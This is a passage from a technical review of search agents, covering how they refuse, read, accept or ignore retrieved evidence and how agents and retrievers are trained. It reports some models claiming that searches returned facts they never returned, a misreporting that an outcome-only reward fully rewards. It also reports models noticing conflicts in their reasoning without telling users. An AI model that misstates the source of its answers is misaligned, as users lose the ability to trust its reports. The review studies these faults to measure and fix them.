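| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% → 57% | 50% → 26% | 12% → 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% → 3% | 41% → 40% | 32% → 33% |
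| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% → 4% | 51% → 47% | 41% → 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% → 1% | 96% → 94% | 4% → 5% |

The two Qwen3 models together declined 23% of the questions with the ordinary tool. When the tool returned a refusal, they declined 97% and gave almost no wrong answers. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage they had been shown. That probably explains why adding a low-confidence warning to the usual passages failed. Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 24% of questions with the warning and 21% without it.

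Search-R1 almost never declined to answer. Its training rewarded only exact matches with the right answer, so it received no reward for declining. In 72% of its wrong attempts after a refusal, its reasoning described finding information that no search had returned.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest models tested, also ignored the refusal and answered from memory. Chandradevan and colleagues count this as a failure to comply, but it let Opus correctly answer more than 40% of the questions its search tool couldn't help with. Opus was wrong about as often, though the true error rate is lower because string matching rejects some correct answers.

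Telling these two models in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better, but it also reduced their correct answers. Opus declined 21% of questions, up from 1%. Its correct answers fell from 41% to 26% and its wrong ones only from 51% to 47%, so about four in five of the new refusals replaced a correct answer. Sonnet did better, losing about 3 points of correct answers and 6 of wrong ones. Someone who just wants the most correct answers would be better off without the instruction, but it may suit someone who needs every answer to rest on a document, because an answer from memory could be out of date.

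The refusals in the table also rely on perfect knowledge of which questions the collection can't answer, whereas a real tool has to estimate this. Chandradevan and colleagues built a simple detector from BM25's scores and tuned it to refuse wrongly on no more than 5% of answerable questions. With it, Qwen3-8B declined only 26% of the unanswerable ones. A language model acting as a stricter judge refused at least once on 61–71% of unanswerable questions, but also on 28–36% of answerable ones, where an agent that obeys the refusal loses the answer.

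Detection would probably be even harder on BrowseComp-Plus. An early search there often returns no evidence, even though the collection contains all of it. If a tool reported failure after one poor result, an agent that followed it would stop before making the later searches that find the answer.

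## Evidence returned by search but not opened or not accepted

A search can list the right document without the agent opening it, and a length limit can keep the needed passage out of the context. Even with the passage in context, the model in the Marta Quill example may read that the lighthouse switched to electric light in 1931 and still keep its earlier belief that the year was 1912. Or it may settle on 1931 but run out of steps before it writes an answer.

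Two studies from late 2026 measure these losses. One uses facts that changed after the models' training, and the other confronts models with their own earlier mistakes.

### Facts that changed after training

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cut-off that developers had reported for the models tested. The facts cover sports transfers, company revenues, drug labels and deaths. Each has an outdated value and a current one, so an out-of-date answer is easy to tell from other mistakes. For example, Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. In a prompt dated 8 August, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, to check the claim that Alex Chriss held the post. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim.

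Luna used OpenAI's own web search there. For a controlled comparison, Walters and colleagues ran seven model configurations on 223 of the facts. Each fact had a fixed list of ten search results, which every configuration received whatever query it wrote. The researchers inserted the page with the current value into the 62 lists that lacked it, so any failure came after retrieval.

| Model | Accuracy on plain questions | Answers counted | Attempts that opened no page |
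|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's own search | 93.5% | 201 | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 195 | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 213 | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 172 | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 173 | 7.9% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 174 | 64.6% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 89.6% | 182 | 56.5% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 155 | 76.0% |

With frozen results, accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%, but these figures exclude questions a model declined to answer, which favours models that decline more often. Qwen3-8b's 85.8% is 133 right answers out of 155. Over all 223 facts, its accuracy would be about 60%, and GLM-5.3-Flash's would fall from 94.4% to about 90%.

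Models that opened more pages weren't clearly more accurate. Gpt-oss-120b opened a page in almost every attempt and gemma-4-31b in about a third, yet both scored about 92%. The comparison is loose, because the page-opening rates cover all six types of prompt in the study, while accuracy covers only plain questions. A snippet is often enough, since the current value appeared in at least one snippet for 91% of the deaths and 90% of the financial facts, though for only 8% of the drug-label changes.

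Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its attempts with OpenAI's search, compared with 9.9% with the frozen results. How much a model reads therefore depends on the search tool and its settings as well as on the model. OpenAI's search returned an average of 23 results at a time and the frozen lists had ten, but the study doesn't test whether this caused the difference.

Across the seven configurations, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. The gap was much larger in sport, where the open models gave the old club in 20.2% of answers from snippets and in one of 48 that cited an opened page. Snippets contained the new club for 72% of the players and the old one for 70%, so snippets alone often gave a model both clubs.

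These figures don't show how many errors opening a page would prevent. Qwen3-8b, the least accurate model, also opened the fewest pages, so the snippet-only answers come disproportionately from a weak model.

### Putting the page in the prompt

In a further experiment, Walters and colleagues varied access to the page directly, using 50 claims about footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026. Each claim named the former club, so endorsing it was always a mistake. The table shows how often three models endorsed these claims with no evidence, with the list of search results, and with the player's Wikipedia page in the prompt. The totals vary because models sometimes returned an empty reply.

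| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma-4-31b had opened no page in any of its 14 failures, and supplying the page removed all of them, so its only problem was not opening pages. Qwen3-8b has trouble using evidence even when it is in the context. Supplying the page only halved its errors, and when the prompt also requested sources, errors fell only from 16 of 50 to 12 of 49.

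With no evidence, qwen3-8b endorsed the old club only once in 50, so its remaining errors probably don't come from memory of that club. Supplying text made it more likely to endorse an outdated claim. A player's Wikipedia page also covers former clubs, so some of these errors may come from taking the wrong club from the right page.

The order of the text may matter too. An agent reads the question before the retrieved pages, so by the time it answers, the question can be many pages back. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed attempts at a different task, finding the one outdated line in a short list of facts. This time they repeated the full prompt after every page the model opened, and 41 attempts succeeded. Because they reran only failures, some of these successes may be luck.

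### How the outdated answer wins inside the model

Walters and colleagues examined the model's internal calculations when the page was in the context and the model still gave the old club. Each layer of a language model revises an internal state, and only the last state produces the next word. The logit lens converts the state after each earlier layer into scores for possible next words. The researchers applied it, along with a related method, at the position where the club's name should begin.

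They compared two prompts for each player. Both contained a short fact sheet that gave the old club as true, followed by a question asking for the player's club. One prompt also included the player's current Wikipedia page.

When qwen3-8b answered correctly, the new club moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When the model failed, the new club was ahead early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. Gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern. Gemma-4-31b had only nine failures, and in those the old club stayed ahead throughout.

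In qwen3-8b, adding the page raised the new club's score by an average of 9.5 when the model answered correctly and 3.4 when it answered wrongly. It lowered the old club's score by 7.4 and 2.4 respectively. The page therefore affected the scores even when the model answered wrongly, but too weakly to replace the old answer.

This describes the failure but does not test its cause. To show that a particular late layer restores the old club, researchers would have to alter the state at that layer and see whether the answer changed. Walters and colleagues leave that test to future work, and it may not give a simple answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier research in which some attention heads favour remembered facts and others favour the supplied text, but the heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly.

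The readout is also approximate, since it tracks only the first token of each distinctive word in a club's name. It matched the model's eventual answer in about 85% of cases. Because the fact sheet also stated the old club, the readout can't separate the effect of the model's memory from the effect of the fact sheet.

### Models confronted with their own mistakes

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested the influence of an earlier belief more directly, using BrowseComp-Plus questions. They had four open models answer from memory, then asked each model the questions it got wrong again, with its own wrong answer already in the conversation. The answer appeared either as a confident statement by the assistant or as a claim by the user, who professed certainty and asked the model to confirm it.

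In this part of the study, the models had no search tools. They received up to 3,000 words from the question's evidence documents, always including the passage with the right answer. The first column of figures shows accuracy with this evidence and no earlier answer in the conversation. The other columns show the change in percentage points when the wrong answer appeared earlier in the conversation.

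| Model | Accuracy, no earlier answer | Confident assistant | Insisting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 73.2% | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5% | −1.1 | −2.4 |

Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, repeated its earlier mistake in 49.1% of its answers when the user insisted. The other three models nearly always accepted the evidence, even when it contradicted an answer they had confidently got wrong. Most of the losses in this table therefore come from one model, and models this size don't seem to resist evidence in general.

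Gpt-oss-120b's 12.6-point loss has a different cause. After the user insisted on the wrong answer, the model declined to answer 34 of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without that answer present, and repeated the mistake on 19. The user had asked for confirmation, so declining to confirm a false claim was sensible in one respect, although the model still didn't give the right answer. The insisting version changed both the speaker and the wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of social pressure from that of the request.

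An earlier wrong answer mattered far more when the evidence was missing. When the passages were on the subject but didn't contain the answer, the four models repeated a confidently stated earlier mistake in 81.8% of the cases where they gave an answer, compared with 9.2% when they had the full evidence. Gemma-4-31B normally declined most of these questions, but its refusal rate fell by 31.9 points when its own wrong answer was in the conversation. Failed searches therefore do more harm once an agent has formed a guess, because it is less likely to admit that it doesn't know.

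### Listed first and left unopened

Qwen3.5 and Nemotron also ran as search agents, on 25 and 26 questions respectively. Each search listed five results with 500-character previews, and the agents could open pages over up to 20 rounds. The experiment compared unaided search with three interventions: putting the gold page at the top of the first result list, placing the decisive passage in the prompt, and placing an unhelpful passage in the prompt as a control.

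Ranking the gold page first ensured that it was listed, but Nemotron and Qwen3.5 still opened a page with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of attempts. Nemotron did so in 38% of attempts without its earlier wrong answer in the conversation and 46% with it, and Qwen3.5 in 40% and 36%. Accuracy rose over unaided search by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 points for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be chance with so few questions.

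Placing the decisive passage in the prompt worked better, raising accuracy over the control passage by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Both agents therefore missed many answers because they saw the passage's title but did not open it, and better ranking could not recover those answers when the passage was already ranked first.

Nemotron's gain was smaller because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 attempts it had the decisive passage from the start, kept searching until the 20-round limit, and then returned no answer even when the system asked for one. It gave an answer in the required format 26 times, and 21 of those were right. Four more answers were right, but the scoring program rejected them because they were in bold type. Given the same passages and no search tools, Nemotron answered 89% correctly, so the evidence was clear enough. The models' reasoning mode was switched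 off in the search runs, which may have made stopping harder.

Neither study varies the number of distractors while keeping the evidence fixed, so they can't show whether a longer result list makes agents less likely to open the right page. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly came closest when they increased the number of results per search from five to 20 for agents whose conversation contained a wrong answer. The average share of gold documents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The longer lists brought in more gold documents and more distractors, and the agents could change their queries in response, so the small change in accuracy could mean that a benefit and a harm cancelled out or that the longer lists had no effect.

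### When accepting the document is the mistake

In both studies the supplied evidence was correct, so a model that kept its old answer was wrong. In practice, a retrieved document can be false when the model's original answer is correct.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models a sentence with a false answer to a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, but these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models had first given their own answer. Committing to an answer made them more resistant to new text, as it did Nemotron, but here the resistance helped because the text was false. All five models in the study were more resistant on well-known subjects than on obscure ones.

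Document quality also matters, which helps explain why older studies disagreed. According to Jeripity Venkata, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in an existing passage, probably because the rest of the passage still pointed to the original. When researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed them about 96% of the time.

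An agent that meets such a conflict could at least tell the user. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five leading models documents that contradicted correct answers the models had reliably given beforehand. Roughly a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Google's Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so they detected some conflicts without telling the user.

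Evidence utilisation measures none of this, because it covers only cases where the system has retrieved sufficient evidence. A model trained to accept every retrieved document would probably score very well on it, but would also repeat any error in those documents.

### A chain of five probabilities

The accounting identity has one term, u, for everything that happens after retrieval. The steps in these two studies can be written separately. Let L be the event that the search lists a page with the evidence, O that the agent opens it, C that the needed passage reaches the context, A that the model accepts it over any earlier belief, and D that the system delivers the resulting answer in a usable form. The probability of a correct answer by this route is:

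P(L) · P(O given L) · P(C given L, O) · P(A given L, O, C) · P(D given L, O, C, A)

Overall accuracy also includes correct answers from other sources, such as memory. The example below leaves these out for simplicity and uses invented probabilities to show how 100 questions might pass through the chain.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Questions left | Lost here | Share of errors due to retrieval, if retrieval ends here | u, if retrieval ends here |
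|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 27% | 0.34 |
| Opened | 0.75 | 60 | 20 | 55% | 0.45 |
| In context | 0.80 | 48 | 12 | 71% | 0.56 |
| Accepted | 0.75 | 36 | 12 | | |
| Delivered | 0.75 | 27 | 9 | | |

The system's accuracy is 27%, but whether its main problem is retrieval or utilisation depends on the definition of retrieval. Retrieval accounts for 27% of the 73 errors if it ends when the search lists the page, and for 71% if it ends when the passage reaches the context.

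The number of questions lost at a step is also a poor guide to how much fixing it would raise accuracy. Perfect listing would save 20 questions at that step, but the later steps would still lose most of them, so accuracy would rise only from 27% to about 34%. Perfect acceptance would save 12 questions and raise accuracy to 36%. In general, perfecting a step with success probability p divides accuracy by p, so fixing the step with the lowest probability raises accuracy the most. This assumes that the saved questions are as likely as the others to pass the later steps, which is optimistic if they are harder.

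An agent can skip opening a page if the search snippet contains the answer. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, ran a GPT-5.4 agent on 100 SealQA questions with three commercial search engines. With Brave, one of the three, the result lists supported the right answer for 30 questions, but the agent opened a supporting page for only three of them. Counting the other 27 as failures to open would be wrong, since the agent may have answered from the snippet.

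Opening a page also doesn't guarantee that its text reaches the model. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI's search service fetched the new version of a changed page but still answered about 60% of follow-up questions from the old version. These answers used about a third fewer input tokens than correct ones. The proposed explanation is that the service answered from a stored copy and used the fetch only to refresh it for next time. To someone who saw only the fetch, the model would appear to have read the new page and rejected its contents.

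It is hard to tell whether a system accepted the evidence when it gives no answer. When Nemotron was given the decisive passage, it produced a usable answer in 26 of 51 attempts (0.51), and 21 of those 26 answers were correct (0.81), so it answered correctly in 0.41 of all attempts. What it would have answered in the other 25 is mostly unknown.

### Where retrieval ends and use begins

In published results, the share of errors attributed to retrieval can depend heavily on where retrieval is taken to end. When Li and Zhao had an agent look for a particular scientific paper with keyword search, it got 407 of 540 questions wrong. In 64 of these, the search never listed the paper. In 277, the search listed it but the agent never tried to look inside, and in 66 the agent tried and still answered wrongly. Retrieval accounts for 16% of the errors if it ends when the search lists the paper, and 84%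 if it ends when the agent tries to look inside.

Li and Zhao added a rule that made the agent look inside a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. The agent looked inside papers 27.4% more often but reached the right one on only 199 questions, up from 191. Of the 1,720 inspections the rule forced, 22 were of the right paper. Accuracy didn't change, because 60 questions went from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. The difficulty was choosing which paper to open, and an agent can learn to make that choice from previews.

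The share of errors attributed to retrieval also depends on how a study treats unanswered questions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues attributed 48.0% of the errors of Kimi K2.6, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, to retrieval, but only 24.4% when they left out attempts that ended without an answer. Most of those attempts had never retrieved a gold document, so Kimi had probably kept searching because it had found nothing, and it needed better search. Nemotron also left questions unanswered, but it ran out of rounds with the evidence already in its context, so it needed to stop searching sooner.

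For comparison with oracle experiments, it is most useful to count retrieval as complete when the passage reaches the context, because an oracle condition supplies the passage there. By that standard, all 14 of gemma-4-31b's errors with the search results were retrieval failures, even though the right page was on every list. Someone choosing a search engine would instead count retrieval as complete when the page is listed, since a search engine can't make an agent open it. The agent decides which pages to open, and a better retriever or reader won't necessarily improve that decision, so it needs to be measured separately.

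## What to optimise: training the agent, the retriever and the evidence filter

Developers can use the accounting identity to choose which part of a search system to improve once they have measured r (how often the search supplies sufficient evidence), u (accuracy with that evidence) and v (accuracy without it).

### The decision rule

Since accuracy is r·u + (1 − r)·v, each point of recall adds u − v points of accuracy and each point of utilisation adds r points. The room for improvement also matters, since perfect retrieval would add (1 − r)·(u − v) in total and perfect utilisation would add r·(1 − u).

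| System | r | u | v | Accuracy | Gain per point of r | Gain per point of u | Perfect retrieval adds | Perfect use adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented system A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Invented system B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.38 |
| Pandey's 3B model | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro on MuSiQue | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

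The numbers for A and B are purely illustrative. Pandey measured the 3B model's figures, and Joren and colleagues measured Gemini's.

A and B answer almost the same share of questions correctly but need opposite remedies. A low r doesn't determine the remedy either. Search fails on 65% of questions in Pandey's system, but better reading could raise accuracy more than better search, because the model is right only 27% of the time when the answer is in its context.

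For Gemini, a one-point gain in utilisation improves accuracy more than a one-point gain in recall. But Gemini already answers 83% of questions correctly when the context suffices, so perfect retrieval would add more than twice as much accuracy as perfect utilisation. The gain per point is a guide for small adjustments, while the total possible gain is more useful for planning a large project.

All these figures are calculated as if questions that gain evidence were as easy as those that already had it. The questions that gain evidence are probably harder, as they were in Pandey's test, so the table probably overstates the gain from retrieval. The rule also leaves out the effort each change takes. A reranker can be added to an existing agent without training, whereas improving u may mean retraining the model.

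### More documents change both factors

Because r and u both depend on how many documents the search returns, raising one can lower the other by enough to reduce accuracy. Suppose that returning more documents raises r from 0.70 to 0.85, but the extra distractors lower u from 0.90 to 0.70 (again, invented numbers). Then r·u falls from 0.63 to 0.595 and, with v at 0.1, accuracy falls from 0.66 to 0.61. The extra documents would improve accuracy only if u stayed above about 0.76.

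With short passages, the trade-off usually favours more documents. *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) varied how many 100-word Wikipedia passages an agent received per search. With an ordinary retriever and a 7B model, the word-overlap score averaged over seven datasets was 0.498 with one passage, 0.531 with three, 0.546 with five and 0.555 with ten. The score rose at each step, though each extra passage helped less. This fits the experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which a few misleading passages in a short context did little harm.

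In *SEEDS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that retrieving more documents can hurt accuracy when a model searches repeatedly. They tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on six Wikipedia question sets. Going from three passages to ten raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 33.7% when the model searched once, but lowered it from 37.5% to 35.3% when the model could search repeatedly.

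Distraction is one possible reason, but the agent also searched less, 1.49 times per question instead of 2.55. The score dropped most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 27.4% to 21.0%, where searches fell from 4.47 to 2.66 per question. An agent that sees ten passages may treat them as sufficient and stop before finding the second fact that a multi-hop question requires. In that case the longer lists would have lowered r rather than u.

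### What a reward for the final answer teaches

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with reinforcement learning. An attempt earns 1 if the final answer exactly matches an accepted one and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for good queries or careful reading. The training loss excludes the retrieved passages so that the model doesn't learn to produce text that came from the search engine.

Jin and colleagues report that training with this simple reward produced relative gains of 41% for a 7B model and 20% for a 3B one over systems that used the same retriever without the training. *BRIDGE* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, lists an average accuracy of 43.1% across seven datasets for the trained 7B model, against 30.4% for a 7B model that answers from a single batch of passages.

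A wrong answer doesn't show whether the search or the use of evidence failed. Systems A and B would earn nearly the same average reward, 0.58 and 0.575, yet 86% of A's wrong answers follow a failed search, while 89% of B's follow a successful one. Training on the rewards alone can't distinguish the two systems.

A common training method, GRPO, makes the problem concrete. It samples several attempts at the same question and scores each one relative to the group:

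advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

If one attempt in five succeeds, its advantage is 2 and each of the other four gets −0.5. Training then makes everything the model wrote in those four attempts less likely, including a sensible first query that returned poor results. Xiao and colleagues call this the "information-credit gap".

Comparing attempts within a group limits the damage. An attempt gets a negative advantage only if another attempt at the same question did better, which means that a different query could reach the evidence or that the model could answer from memory. Some of the penalty is therefore useful, since it steers the agent towards queries that suit its retriever. But if all five attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so training the agent alone can't help where the retriever never finds the evidence.

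### Training the ranker with the agent

CoSearch trains the agent and a passage ranker at the same time. For each query, a fixed dense retriever returns 50 passages, and the ranker, a 7B language model, picks five for the agent to read.

To justify this, Zeng and colleagues ran an oracle-ranking experiment. If any of the 50 passages contained the right answer as a string of text, they moved those passages to the top. The 7B agent's average score rose from 0.546 to 0.626, and a 3B agent's from 0.440 to 0.558.

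This oracle is weaker than supplying the gold evidence in some respects and stronger in others. It does nothing when none of the 50 passages contains the answer, it does not promote passages that supply a needed link but not the answer, and it promotes some that mention the answer only in passing. But because it uses the answer to choose passages, all five results will contain the answer if many passages mention it, which gives the agent a hint that no real ranker could provide. It is also not a true ceiling, since CoSearch scored slightly higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the 7B agent (0.587 against 0.584).

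The oracle experiment doesn't establish Zeng and colleagues' claim that most errors of trained search agents come from retrieval. It recovered 8 of the 45 points that the 7B agent was missing and 12 of the 3B agent's 56. The remaining points could be reading failures or cases where the evidence wasn't among the 50 passages, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

A ranker is hard to train on final answers because the agent can misread the passages and answer wrongly even when the ranking is good. CoSearch therefore adds a more direct reward, based on whether the ranker puts a passage containing the answer first, in the top three and in the top five. The agent's score is added only if such a passage reached the top three. When none of the 50 passages contains the answer, the agent's score is the only reward.

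GRPO also needs several attempts at the same input, but the agent writes a slightly different query each time. Zeng and colleagues therefore group queries that share most of their words and discard groups of fewer than three.

With the 7B agent, the jointly trained ranker reached 0.568, compared with 0.553 for a ranker trained beforehand and frozen, and 0.546 with no ranker. Joint training therefore added only 1.5 points over the frozen ranker, and some of that could be chance variation between training runs. The headline 6.6% gain is relative to Search-R1's 0.533.

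Removing the agent's score from the ranker's reward lowered performance by 2.1 points on questions that need several facts and by 0.7 on single-fact questions. That makes sense, because a reward based on the answer string gives no credit for a linking passage like Marta Quill's biography.

### Giving the retriever credit for answers

BRIDGE trains the retriever instead of adding a ranker. It leaves the stored passages' numerical representations fixed and adjusts the part that turns the agent's query, together with the text leading up to it, into numbers. For each candidate passage, it asks how likely the agent's language model would be to produce the right answer after reading it:

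credit for a passage = P(retrieved)·P(right answer given the passage) / the same product summed over all candidates

Suppose the retriever gives one passage a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the model would produce the right answer with probability 0.1 after the first and 0.6 after the second. The products are 0.06 and 0.24, which normalise to credits of 0.2 and 0.8. Training then moves the retriever's probabilities towards those values.

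A second signal comes from the final reward. It strengthens the credited passages after a successful attempt and weakens them after a failed one. This recreates the credit problem for the retriever. If the retriever found the right passage and the agent misread it, this signal pushes the retriever away from the passage that best supported the answer. The likelihood signal pushes the retriever towards that passage, and it still works when every attempt at a question fails.

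Xiao and colleagues also tested whether to tune the retriever or the agent first, starting from VT-Search, an agent already trained with a fixed retriever. Tuning the retriever first gave larger gains, especially on questions that need several facts. This is plausible, since an agent can learn to combine two facts only if the search returns both. BRIDGE also puts the retriever first, but it updates both parts throughout training.

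| Model | VT-Search | BRIDGE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, seven datasets | 34.4% | 41.5% | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven datasets | 45.9% | 48.2% | 2.3 |

BRIDGE's gains are concentrated in questions that need several facts, where the 3B model averaged 34.5%, against 24.9% for the best competing system. On PopQA's single-fact questions, BRIDGE trailed VT-Search with both models.

The 7.1-point gain depends on the choice of comparison. Xiao and colleagues report an average of 33.6% for the 3B Search-R1. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran a later version of Search-R1 on the same seven datasets and got 37.2%, while another trained agent, AutoRefine, reached 38.6%. Against those scores, BRIDGE's lead would be 4.3 or 2.9 points. This is only a rough check, since the two teams' set-ups may differ in other ways, but it suggests that an untuned baseline can account for a good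 part of a reported gain.

### A document's value over a whole search

The biography in the Quill example is a problem for BRIDGE too. At the first search, reading it barely changes the probability that the model will write "1931", so BRIDGE gives it no more credit than an irrelevant page. Any method that scores a document by whether it immediately helps answer the question has the same problem.

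Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence* (unrelated to the BRIDGE system), tried to measure how common such documents are. They ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with up to four searches per question and ten passages per search. They then deleted each passage the agent had read, one at a time, kept everything before that point unchanged and let the agent continue without it.

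One question asks for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't mention her party, so a reader given only that passage couldn't answer the question. The agent included her name in its next query and found her party in the results.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave each passage two scores. Its one-step usefulness is how much a model's answer improves when the model reads only that passage, compared with answering from memory. Its value over the search combines how much deleting it worsens the final answer, reduces the gold evidence retrieved by the next query, and adds search turns. Over 23,322 observations, the correlation between the scores was −0.026, almost zero. Of the passages, 35.7% had no one-step usefulness, yet deleting them harmed the search.

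The 35.7% figure adds little evidence beyond the correlation, as they acknowledge. Only 3.3% of passages had any one-step usefulness, and 36.9% scored high on value over the search, so the figure would be 35.6% even if the two scores were unrelated. When they replaced the one-step score with scores from BM25 and a reranking model, which vary much more, the correlation remained close to zero.

A more serious doubt is that the deletion score may be noisy. On average, deleting a passage slightly improved the final answer (by 0.02 on the word-overlap scale) and the next query's results, though it also lengthened the search a little. If a third of the passages were essential, deletion should do clear harm on average. More likely, deleting almost any passage changes what a small model does next, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Such random changes would hide a real correlation.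 Comparing deletions of HotpotQA's marked gold passages with deletions of other passages would show how much of the score is noise.

Their evidence on how linking documents work is stronger. They compared names that help distinguish gold passages from others with names that appear only in non-gold passages. The agent carried 6.1% of the first group into its next query, against 1.5% of the second. But it wasn't clearly more likely to carry forward names from the supposedly essential passages than names from other useful passages, and the difference between these two changed direction between a pilot and the full study.

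The study therefore doesn't show how many documents matter only for later searches, and it covers a single 7B agent. It does show that one-step scores are an unreliable training target for such an agent. *Bridge Starvation* describes memory systems that search only once and find the fact about the person named in the question, but never the facts linked to it. It proposes a simple fix in which a language model names one linking entity and the same retriever searches for that entity in a second pass.

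### Letting the agent choose from previews

SEEDS addresses evidence admission, the choice of which retrieved documents enter the model's context. After each search, the agent gets ten short previews, each with a title and a passage that overlaps with the query. It then chooses which documents, if any, to read in full. DeepResearch-Slice also reduces the text the model reads, but it uses a trained filter, whereas SEEDS can let the agent choose without any training.

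The researchers added previews to two agents, both using QwQ-32B. The plain agent reads retrieved passages directly. Search-o1 has the model analyse the documents in a separate step and passes on only what the model extracts.

| Agent | Accuracy, six datasets | Passages read in full per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, top three results | 37.5% | 7.7 | 2.55 |
| Plain, chooses how many top results | 36.9% | 7.7 | 2.67 |
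| Plain, with SEEDS | 41.6% | 3.1 | 2.00 |
| Search-o1, top ten results | 42.5% | 30.2 | 3.02 |
| Search-o1, with SEEDS | 43.3% | 12.6 | 3.03 |

The plain agent gained four to five points while reading less than half as many passages in full. An agent reading the same number of passages from the top of the list would have missed about 44% of those the plain agent chose. On harder questions with live web search, Search-o1's average accuracy rose from 9.3% to 11.8%, and the number of pages it opened fell from 28 to 8.

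The saving for the plain agent is smaller than it looks, because the count of text read leaves out the previews. With ten previews per search, each up to 60 tokens long, two searches can add 1,200 tokens to the 528 tokens of full passages. The agent that chose how many top results to read used 1,267 tokens, so the agent with SEEDS may have seen more text in total. It also saw parts of ten results instead of about three, and some previews may already have contained the answer. The gain could therefore come as much from seeing more of the results as from filtering them. The saving is clearer on live web pages, which are long.

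The gain also shrank with a stronger model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, SEEDS changed Search-o1's accuracy by +1.0 points on HotpotQA, +1.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, −1.4 on NQ and 0 on a set of expert exam questions. It still cut the number of documents read by roughly half. With a strong model, choosing from previews appears to reduce reading more than it improves accuracy.

To test the agent against distractors, Liu and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the ten results that lacked the answer with passages on the same subject from further down the ranking. The agent with SEEDS opened fewer than 8% of the new passages, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 41.6% to 42.9%. The plain agent that chose how many top results to read fell from 36.9% to 33.4%. But an agent that read all ten results improved from 35.3% to 36.9%, which suggests that the new passages were no more harmful than the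 ones they replaced. Some of the removed passages may also have held intermediate facts needed to reach the answer, since such passages often don't contain the answer itself.

SEEDS-R1 trains a 7B model to make this choice. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the agent gains 0.15 for each useful document it opens and loses 0.05 for each useless one. If the final answer is wrong, it also loses 0.15 for every useful document it previewed but never opened. For HotpotQA, the useful documents are the articles that annotators marked as supporting the answer, so a linking document earns credit. During training, the share of visible useful HotpotQA documents that the agent opened rose from 42% to 88%, while the number of documents it read per question across the training data rose only from 1.3 to 2.1. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 39.3%, with mixed results across datasets.

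### Retrieved or remembered

An outcome reward is the same for remembered and retrieved answers, so it can also reward an agent for misreporting its evidence. Huang and colleagues describe a Search-R1 model that was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. None of its retrieved passages named the city, yet the model wrote that the search results named Paris. The answer was right, so the attempt would earn the full reward.

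SOAR separates what the agent retrieves from what it remembers. Whenever the agent searches, the model also lists what it remembers about the query, without seeing its earlier reasoning. The agent then sees the search results labelled as external and the remembered list labelled as internal, and must declare which one its answer relies on. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.2 for proper format and 0.1 for an answer that matches the text of the declared source. The Rationale-Aware Reward, by contrast, gives the model credit for extracting the useful information, regardless of whether it could have known the answer already.

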